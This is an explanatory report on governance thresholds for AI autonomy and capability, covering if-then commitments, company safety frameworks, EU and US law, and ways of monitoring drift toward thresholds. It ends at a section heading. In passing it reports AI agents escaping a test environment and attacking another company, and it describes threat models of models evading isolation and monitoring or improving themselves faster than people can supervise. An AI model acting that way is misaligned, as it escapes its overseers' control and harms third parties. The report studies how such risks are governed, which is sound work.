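# Governance thresholds for AI autonomy and authority, and how to monitor movement toward them

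## What a governance threshold is

A governance threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is a point, set in advance, at which the obligations of a developer, operator or regulator change. Some thresholds concern what an AI model can do, such as give clear instructions for making a dangerous pathogen or work alone for long stretches. Others concern what people allow a deployed system to decide, such as which ambulance goes to which caller. A company that reaches a threshold may have to add safeguards, notify a public authority or hold back a release.

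Other industries used risk thresholds long before AI developers did. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including Google, OpenAI and Zhipu.ai made voluntary commitments on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, monitor how close a model is to breaching them, and specify what they would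 do if it did. They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

There are several reasons to fix a threshold in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, points out that defences against the gravest harms, such as biological weapons, may require substantial money and time before a model's release. It also warns that without predefined thresholds companies may decide on safety measures ad hoc. A company with a finished model and a launch date also has a strong incentive to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues write that a limit can prevent this kind of motivated reasoning.

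### The four parts of a threshold

Every threshold has a quantity that someone measures, a value that counts as crossing, a person or body who judges whether the crossing has happened, and a duty that follows. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold for the computation used to train a general-purpose model. It is set at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Above that, the Act treats the model as posing "systemic risk", and the provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against attack.

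Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission finds that the argument is not well enough supported, it rejects it and the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model that no provider has notified. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has had the power to fine these providers since 2 August 2026.

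A good deal depends on who judges whether a threshold has been crossed, though the number itself tends to attract more attention. In the EU procedure, the provider counts its own computation and the Commission makes the final decision. In a company's voluntary framework, the developer may well set the threshold, run the tests and judge the result. Roles also need to be assigned within a company, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on this allocation because, of the Code's three measures on who manages risk, it most needs clarification.

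A threshold's value is a choice, and whoever made it can change it. Banks, for example, score every borrower on the same scale of creditworthiness, but they lower the score needed for a loan when the economy grows and raise it when the economy shrinks.

### Autonomy, authority and accountability

The computation behind a given model is settled once training ends. The role that a deployed system plays in an organisation is not, and it can change long after anyone last classified the system. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, propose that regulators and operators track this role along three dimensions:

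- **Autonomy** is how far a system can carry out a process without human intervention or supervision.
- **Authority** is the power to settle a decision, as opposed to informing someone who settles it.
- **Accountability** is the way responsibility for decisions and their outcomes falls on the people and organisations involved, including who must explain a failure and put it right.

Their example is an AI system in an emergency dispatch centre. At first the system only advises. It might suggest that a call sounds like a cardiac arrest, but a human dispatcher chooses the ambulance and is accountable for the choice. As the centre relies on it for more work, the system begins to act in real time without anyone supervising each step, so its autonomy has risen. Its authority has also risen if its ranking of the calls now determines which crew leaves first. Accountability has spread across dispatchers,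 developers and city managers, and after a bad outcome each can blame the others. The example comes from a captioned diagram, not a study of a real dispatch centre, so it explains the concepts but doesn't show how often such shifts happen.

The dimensions often move together, but not always. Engin and Hand describe a bank's algorithm that scans transactions for fraud. If it only flags suspicious payments for a person to review, it can have great autonomy but little authority. If the bank lets the same algorithm decline payments by itself, the algorithm's authority increases sharply, even though it detects fraud the same way. Authority can also grow without any change to the software. When doctors almost never override a diagnostic tool that is officially advisory, the tool has acquired *de facto authority*, meaning that its output determines most decisions in practice.

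The AI Act attaches duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight to systems it classes as "high-risk". The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples for emergency calls. An assistant that listens in and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency is high-risk, and so is a system that ranks calls by urgency and routes the responders. A tool that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords falls outside this part of the list. The legal threshold therefore lies between transcribing a call and evaluating it. The dispatch system evaluates calls both as an adviser and as a dispatcher, so it is high-risk in either role.

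This supports Engin and Hand's complaint about fixed categories, though perhaps less strongly than it first appears. The Act places the dispatch system in a strict category while it is still only advising, so an operator gains little by calling it advisory. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), writing about employment, reads the Commission's draft guidelines in the same spirit: a human's formal final say will not necessarily keep a system out of the high-risk category. What the label cannot do is register the change. On the day the dispatchers stop checking the suggestions, the category is the same as it was the day before, and no new classification prompts the operator to look again. (The high-risk duties for systems of this type do not apply until 2 December 2027 in any case.)

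The Act does have one test based on influence. Under Article 6, as quoted in Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, a system on the high-risk list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". But a system's influence can grow after the assessment. A summarising tool that staff check carefully in its first month may shape their decisions a year later, when they have stopped opening the original files.

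Engin and Hand make the general case with several examples of this kind. The same language model can summarise articles in one office and support clinical decisions in another. A recommendation algorithm classified as "low-risk" may behave differently as its training data change, without crossing any boundary that would trigger a review. Human moderators may formally approve every flagged post, but approve so many that their approval is superficial. In each case the classification rests on assumptions that no longer hold. This report uses *drift* to mean a system's gradual movement toward a threshold without any single decision to move it. Engin and Hand propose that overseers ask where a system stands on each dimension and which way it is moving before they ask which category it belongs in.

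They would keep categories, because a regulator has to approve or reject a product, and a position on a continuous scale doesn't settle which until someone sets a cutoff. They compare this to body mass index, which varies continuously, though doctors use the values 25 and 30 to define "overweight" and "obese" and to decide on treatment. They would keep the AI Act's tiers as a baseline and track movement within them. They also concede that categories can be too flexible, since rules that shift with every fluctuation respond to noise and leave companies unsure what the rules are. One threshold they would set is the point at which a system passes from giving information to exercising authority.

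The larger difficulty is measurement. Engin and Hand suggest building a measure of authority from components such as who gives final approval and who can override the system, much as statisticians build an inflation rate from many prices. They acknowledge that robust, validated measures have yet to be developed. For now, an operator can use the framework to decide what to watch, but not to determine how much movement is too much.

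### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The choice of which quantity to measure has been discussed more for models than for deployed systems. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold, based on the computation used in training, what the model can do, or the probability and severity of harm. They see these quantities as linked, since more computation has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage. Harm is what people ultimately care about, but it is much the hardest of the three to estimate.

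A *compute threshold*, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP, is useful because developers can forecast a model's compute early in its development, but it is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum observes that better algorithms may allow developers to build risky systems with less compute than expected, so a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities while flagging many large, benign ones for evaluation. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny and some early precautions, but not to decide whether a model may be released.

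A *capability threshold*, which is defined by what a model can do, serves that second purpose. For example, if tests show that a model can give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further, or else pause. Developers use this type of threshold most often in their own safety frameworks. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, and more closely related to harm than a count of arithmetic operations. But how dangerous a capability is also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to the model, and how well prepared society is. Koessler and colleagues note that a developer may set the threshold too strictly by considering only whether a capability *could* lead to disaster, and not how likely that is.

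A *risk threshold* limits the harm directly. It might require that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points. In principle this is the right standard. It can also put different dangers in the same units, so that a company does not unknowingly tolerate ten times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. But nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI. Frontier AI lacks the long records and well-understood failure modes that aviation regulators can draw on, and it may fail in ways without precedent. A hard limit would also encourage companies to produce low estimates.

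Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. The first step is to state how much risk is acceptable, for example of deaths from an engineered disease. The second is to build a risk model that traces the paths from an AI model's abilities through the acquisition of a weapon to the deaths. The third is to use the risk model to find the level of biological capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That capability level becomes the threshold, and the developer tests for it directly. Setting the acceptable level of risk is a question of values as much as of engineering, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to do it.

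A capability threshold derived in this way inherits the uncertainty of the risk model behind it. Koessler and colleagues accept this when they say that risk thresholds should inform decisions, not determine them. But deriving the threshold from a risk model lets outsiders see the reasoning and dispute a particular step, which is difficult when a company simply announces a threshold.

None of this fits the dispatch system very well, because its training computation and measured abilities might stay the same while dispatchers hand it more and more of the decision. Only a new risk estimate for the system in use could reflect that change. The AI Act has a similar division. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing describes it as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Autonomy matters for both, since the Commission may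 consider a model's level of autonomy when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk, according to the copy of the law in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*.

### Leading and lagging indicators

An *indicator* is a quantity measured repeatedly to see where a system stands relative to a threshold. A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes afterward.

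In the dispatch centre, a useful leading indicator would be the override rate, the share of the system's suggestions that dispatchers reject or change. Suppose they overrode one suggestion in five in January and one in fifty by December. A good deal of authority would have passed to the system, even if nobody had been hurt. Engin and Hand propose regular audits of this rate for hospitals that use diagnostic AI. The rate is ambiguous on its own, because dispatchers would also override less if the suggestions had improved, but a fall gives a manager a reason to investigate and some time to do so.

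The serious-incident reports that the AI Act requires from providers of systemic-risk models can serve as a lagging indicator. They are firmer evidence in one respect, since something has gone wrong. But the count stays at zero until the first incident, and for harms that are rare and very large, a long run of zeros is weak evidence of safety.

Action can likewise be preemptive or reactive. *Preemptive* action is based on a threshold or leading indicator and comes before the harm it is meant to prevent. *Reactive* action follows harm that has already occurred. The EU's notification rule is modestly preemptive, because the two weeks can start when a provider learns that its model will reach the threshold. A warning level set short of a threshold also allows preemptive action. Koessler and colleagues suggest that developers use data on near misses and small-scale harm to help decide where to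 set a capability threshold, so that the response to a minor accident also helps prevent a major one.

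## Capability thresholds for AI models

Most capability thresholds come with a commitment from the developer. Karnofsky (2024), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives the general form of an *if-then commitment*: if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to meet that condition. His example is a model that can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of such a model must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it.

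The conditional form lets a company commit before anyone knows when the capability will arrive. A developer that expects dangerous models next year and one that expects them in twenty years can make the same promise, because they disagree only about the date. Karnofsky argues that the form also lets companies plan expensive precautions ahead without slowing development unnecessarily.

He calls capability X a *tripwire*. By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks containing tripwires, but with little explanation of how they had chosen them. Karnofsky doesn't hold this against the companies, since thorough research on every tripwire could have taken years while models went on improving. He offers five criteria for choosing them:

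- A plausible threat model connects the capability to harm. If developers deployed the model widely without special precautions, it would add to the risks that society already faces.
- The precautions could be difficult. If they were easy, nobody would need to promise them in advance.
- Without precautions, the damage could be very large. Karnofsky looks for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
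- The description of the capability is clear enough to guide the design of a decisive test.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

He derives six candidates from this and presents all of them as preliminary. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and one concerns cheap, professional-quality persuasion. The sixth is the ability to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

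### A worked case: AI research without people

The threat scenario begins with a model that can do the work of an AI company's research staff. The company uses it to build a better model, which is also a better researcher and helps build the next one. This is usually called *recursive self-improvement*. In a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that the fully autonomous version "is not happening today". It also warned that, without sufficient safeguards, AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise, and that people could lose practical control over how it develops. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's capability thresholds, says that new capabilities and risks might appear too quickly for the company's existing practices to identify and mitigate them.

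This can happen even if nobody misuses the model and the company never releases it. A threshold that applied only at release would therefore not cover this scenario.

The next step is to identify the capability that the scenario depends on. The scenario needs a model that does a researcher's whole job, or enough of it to speed up progress sharply. Writing code quickly is not enough, because researchers also choose questions, design experiments and interpret results. A developer can define the threshold by the worker the model could replace or by how much faster research would have to go. A useful threshold is higher than "helps with programming", which models passed long ago, but low enough to give warning before a self-improvement loop is running at full speed.

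Karnofsky suggests designing a test for a capability by starting from a *limit eval*, the hardest evaluation of that capability that a developer could in principle run and base a decision on. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task that is as difficult as making the weapon. For AI research, the model might get a computing budget and have to produce a better model with no staff involved.

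Few companies would run a limit eval every month. Its main use is to guide the design of cheaper tests, so that failing one should be strong evidence that a model would also fail the limit eval. Passing a cheaper test doesn't show that the model would pass the limit eval, since a model that passes an easy programming test may still be unable to run a research programme. Karnofsky observes that most evaluations are much easier than the tasks that would make a catastrophe possible, so they can reassure people only while models still fail them.

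A model's ability to automate AI research is harder to test safely than its ability to help with weapons. An amateur who completes the harmless task in a weapons test has made nothing dangerous, but a model that passes a full test of automated research has carried out that research. A careful developer would keep the test small and contained, and so would learn less about what the model could do with a whole company's resources.

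OpenAI starts with the cheaper kind of test, running automated evaluations on every model its framework covers. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the capability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts. OpenAI treats any single set of results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

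Finally, the required response has to suit the scenario. A developer can guard against a would-be bioterrorist by training the model to refuse and monitoring its users, but those measures do little about automated research inside the company. Automated research calls for protection against theft of the model, close supervision of the model's internal work, limits on what it may change, or a halt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges safeguards by stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at scale after release. The early stages matter most for automated research.

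### How the companies word the threshold

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels for each area OpenAI tracks. A *High* capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a *Critical* capability could open unprecedented new ones. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

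For AI self-improvement, a model reaches the High level in OpenAI's framework when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The framework lists only stronger security as a response to this level. OpenAI treats the level mainly as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as a point by which it should have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security.

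Critical means that the model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators meets the definition. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement equivalent to the step from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

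The lagging indicator is slow. If "several months" means three, a company would have gone through about three generations of models, each in four weeks, before the evidence was complete. Under OpenAI's own threat model, oversight is most likely to fail during those months. Protection therefore depends nearly entirely on the leading indicator, which is also the vaguer of the two because OpenAI doesn't state which tasks the agent must do better than a human scientist, or by how much.

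In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, split its own threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy into two. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to strengthen security and make a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. The upper threshold was a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", a measure that combines growth in computation with gains in efficiency. Anthropic defined this as two years of progress, at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024, within a single year. It estimated that average at about 35-fold growth a year, so two years' progress in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. A sustained doubling of the pace would therefore reach the upper threshold, and Anthropic could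 also treat it as reached based on a projection, before the year ended.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *Critical Capability Levels*. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, one level for AI research applies when developers have used a model to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Another applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at a comparable cost. The cost condition is sensible because a model that could replace a research team for a hundred times the team's salaries would not speed up progress very much.

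The companies have revised these documents repeatedly. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Still, the 2025 texts show how differently companies can set thresholds for a similar scenario. If a model tripled the pace of research at each company for a year, Anthropic would have crossed its upper threshold under the definitions above. OpenAI would not have met its lagging indicator, and would have to decide whether the model counted as superhuman. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a tripling is "substantial", which it presumably would be.

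Another difficulty with any threshold based on pace is working out what caused the change. A company that doubles its computers and staff will probably make faster progress even if its models contribute nothing. OpenAI's definition requires the model to be "causing" the improvement, so the company has to estimate how quickly it would have progressed without the model.

None of OpenAI's thresholds limits autonomy as such. An earlier version of the framework had a single category called Model Autonomy. The 2025 version splits it up, and of the resulting parts only self-improvement has High and Critical levels. The ability to survive and replicate without help became a "research category", as did *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions sufficient for something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI studies these abilities, but the framework sets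 no level at which the company must act.

Autonomy still affects OpenAI's requirements indirectly. If a model reaches High in any tracked area, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. The report may argue, among other things, that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, but that argument weakens as models become more capable. OpenAI also notes that a model with both advanced hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past isolation and monitoring, making it harder for the company to track every other risk. This is a good reason to treat autonomy as more than a research topic, and OpenAI has left room to do so by saying it will decide on milestones as the category matures.

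### Disputes over wording

Phrases such as "highly performant" and "superhuman" leave a lot to judgement. This can lead to disputes, as it did in July 2026 over a threshold for hacking rather than AI research. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked another company. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if this did not cross into Critical, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe type of vulnerability, such as one giving an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

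Both readings have some basis in the text. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. One break-in does not demonstrate that ability across all severity levels or many systems. But a model is also Critical if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal, and the July attack looks closer to that. A reader who knew every fact about the incident could still be unsure whether it met the threshold.

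The required safeguards have the same problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum critique, approves of the general direction of OpenAI's measures against misuse but objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It makes the same objection to the measures against misaligned models. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check either whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether the company's safeguards are sufficient.

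One reply is that a developer can act without resolving the uncertainty. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, and in September its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold. OpenAI's framework also commits the company to start work on safeguards when a model *appears likely* to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. The exact wording of a threshold matters less if a company consistently treats "we cannot rule it out" as a crossing.

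A threshold can also be too precise. One set at 80 percent on a particular test would be easy to check, but the test might turn out to be a poor measure of danger, and developers would have a reason to keep scores just below it. OpenAI treats scores as indications and bases the decision on all the evidence. That is reasonable in itself. The law has many equally loose standards, such as "reasonable care", and they work because a court decides what they mean in a particular case and later courts can follow that decision. In OpenAI's procedure, the advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a committee of its board. Looser wording makes it more important that someone outside the company can review that decision.

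### One threshold for requiring safeguards and another for judging them

How much harm a model will do depends on more than its capabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers' safeguards and testing determine whether anyone can turn a model to cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons. A developer can therefore use a capability threshold to decide when to worry, but needs more than the threshold to decide when to proceed.

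Company frameworks use two kinds of threshold in sequence, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). An *enabling capability threshold* identifies an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer deployed the model without additional safeguards. When a model crosses it, the developer must assess the model more closely and strengthen protections, though harm won't necessarily follow. An *acceptable training or deployment threshold* then applies to the model together with its safeguards, and determines whether the company may release it or train it further. At this stage the company considers what the model can do, how well the safeguards work, and how resilient society is.

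A model that can give a novice real help with a biological weapon has permanently crossed the enabling threshold. The developer can train it to refuse such requests, add a monitor that blocks dangerous conversations, and hire experts to try to get around both safeguards. If the experts fail, the model may pass the deployment threshold with its biological knowledge intact. OpenAI stresses in its framework that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

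A model's risk rating can also depend on how it is released. Meta rates risk as moderate, high or critical for a proposed deployment, and it distinguishes between a closed service, a limited release and an open release of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Someone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals and run it without monitoring, so a model might be acceptable as a closed service but not as an open release.

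Meta starts from outcomes more generally. It first describes the catastrophes it must not enable, then asks whether its model would uniquely enable one of the scenarios leading to them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests this approach may be a promising compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds. It also suggests the approach may provide a conceptual link between capability thresholds and risk thresholds.

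For most companies, the deployment threshold is the less precise of the two. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. None of these phrases specifies how much risk may remain. OpenAI does ask that the report behind the decision list the ways severe harm could occur, match each one to safeguards, give evidence of how well they work, and assess the remaining risk. The company therefore has to set out its reasoning, but it judges that reasoning against an imprecise standard.

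The scheme works less well for automated AI research than for weapons. A developer can test a weapons safeguard by attacking it. When a model does most of a company's research, the main safeguard is human supervision of work that people may no longer follow in detail, and it is hard to run a trial that would show the supervision is good enough. OpenAI implicitly acknowledged this in April 2025, when it had an enabling threshold for this capability but no matching deployment or development threshold, and its instruction was to halt at Critical until it had written a suitable standard.

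### Thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly chosen thresholds that are easier to check. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs has "high-impact capabilities", which triggers the duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the types of input and output, and benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. They also include the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

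The EU's Code of Practice, which providers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, uses capability thresholds. For each systemic risk it identifies, a provider must define measurable *risk tiers* in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. Each provider therefore proposes which levels of capability count as dangerous, although the EU chose the number that determines which providers must do this work.

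California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also uses training compute to determine which developers it covers. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's for systemic-risk models. Covered developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

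Developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, which thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. This makes if-then commitments partly enforceable, but the company still writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the change with a justification within 30 days.

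New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to bring it closer to California's law and now uses the same figures for computation and revenue. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law specifies a capability at which a developer must stop.

OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet the California law and the EU Code. It covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. The new framework includes manipulation even though OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier, on the grounds that such risks did not fit its definition of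 severe harm.

OpenAI defines severe harm strictly, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The possible causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control. Anthropic used the same two figures in a draft proposal for federal legislation, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A cyberattack that caused $20 billion in damage would be twenty times California's minimum but well below OpenAI's. These figures come at the start of the process because they determine which scenarios are serious enough to have a threshold.

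The main objection to the legal triggers is that training compute is a weak guide to danger and becomes weaker as training methods improve. If training efficiency doubled each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, far below California's threshold. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed. A count of training operations also excludes the computation a user applies when running the model.

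A developer can forecast a model's training compute count before there is a model to test, and the count is hard to dispute. These are considerable advantages for a rule that determines who must test and report. If the rule covers a model that poses little risk, the result is some extra paperwork, and the EU lets the provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Missing a model that does pose such a risk is more serious. The EU can correct this by designating a smaller model under Annex XIII, and the Commission may also amend the threshold as technology changes. A statute with a single fixed number and no power to designate models depends on the legislature to keep it up to date.

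Revenue is an even less direct measure of danger, but a revenue threshold is meant to spare university laboratories and new companies the cost of a full compliance programme. Its weakness is that it also partly exempts a well-funded developer that has trained a very large model but sold very little. In California, such a developer would have to produce transparency reports and incident reports but would not have to publish a framework.

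Proposals from late 2026 would put capability thresholds into law. Amodei suggested five rules for American legislation on 30 November. One would allow a model's training or deployment to be blocked when its capabilities exceed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Another, on automated research, would have developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that the government could block models that independent testing found unsafe.

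OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, gives human control as a reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Both companies describe an if-then commitment that a developer could not rewrite on its own.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Many thresholds depend on a comparison. To decide whether a model gives "meaningful" help with a weapon, a developer has to choose what to compare it with. A moderately capable model may cross the threshold when compared with a search engine, but may not if a rival's model already on the market does the same thing, because the new model then adds nothing. The extra danger over what already exists is called the *marginal risk*, and companies measure it from different starting points. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' approaches in June 2025. The dates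 in OpenAI's row below come from OpenAI's framework.

| Company | What it compared a model with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021, for biological and chemical weapons; its own researchers' 2024 baseline, for AI research |
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline, before safeguards |
| Microsoft | Tools and information currently available, including open-weight models |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models |
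| Amazon | Other publicly available research and existing tools |

A baseline that moves with the market allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent, and every developer accepts a model that raises the current figure by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. After ten releases the chance could be 2 percent, even though every developer stayed within its limit. One company can also raise the baseline for everyone else by releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

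Fixing the baseline at a past date prevents this but disadvantages careful developers. If a competitor has already released an unprotected model with a dangerous ability, a company that holds back an equivalent one loses customers while the public gains little safety. The Forum adds that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a company may be unable to maintain a fixed standard alone. Google similarly wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its own framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

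OpenAI and Anthropic have used one baseline to judge whether a model crosses a capability threshold and another to set the safeguards it needs. OpenAI defines its capability thresholds relative to 2021 or 2024, so a competitor's release cannot change whether a model has crossed one, but it can affect the required safeguards. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection, it may lower its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, which could apply even when the other company was only about to pass a threshold, and it included a commitment to push for regulation.

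OpenAI's rule seems better than a moving baseline in the capability threshold itself. Under that rule, a company that relaxes its safeguards has already declared its model dangerous, and has to say publicly that it is doing less about the danger. Under Meta's comparison with other frontier models, a rival's release might mean that a model never crosses the threshold, which would leave the company with nothing to declare or explain. OpenAI's conditions are still weak in two ways: OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and the phrase "does not meaningfully increase" could allow the creep in the example above. A regulator could avoid part of the problem by fixing one baseline for every developer, since much of the disadvantage of a fixed standard comes from being the only company that keeps to it.

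## The line between advising and deciding

An online shop can use the same language model to draft refunds for a clerk to approve or to issue refunds itself. A capability threshold would treat both uses the same, so for deployed systems the line has to depend on what the system may decide without a person. Engineers had scales for this decades before the first AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web or running code).

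### Scales of automation

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and dates from the 1970s. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built on it. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person.

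For authority, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because it changes what happens when the person does nothing. If a clerk isn't paying attention, a refund waits at level 5 but goes through at level 6. The software's recommendation and the clerk's formal right to refuse it may be the same at both levels.

Parasuraman and his co-authors also separated four functions that a designer can automate to different levels: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A dispatch system might transcribe and analyse emergency calls with no human help but leave the choice of ambulance entirely to the dispatcher. A single overall level would hide this difference. It would also imply that any increase in automation takes control away from people, although better transcription doesn't.

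Designers wanted such scales to predict how well people would work with a machine, but the results have been disappointing. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to comments by fellow human-factors researcher Kaber, agree that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They call the gap between the models' predictions and real-life observations frustrating. A level on a scale can therefore record how a designer divided the work, but it is weak evidence of how people will behave.

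### Five roles for the user

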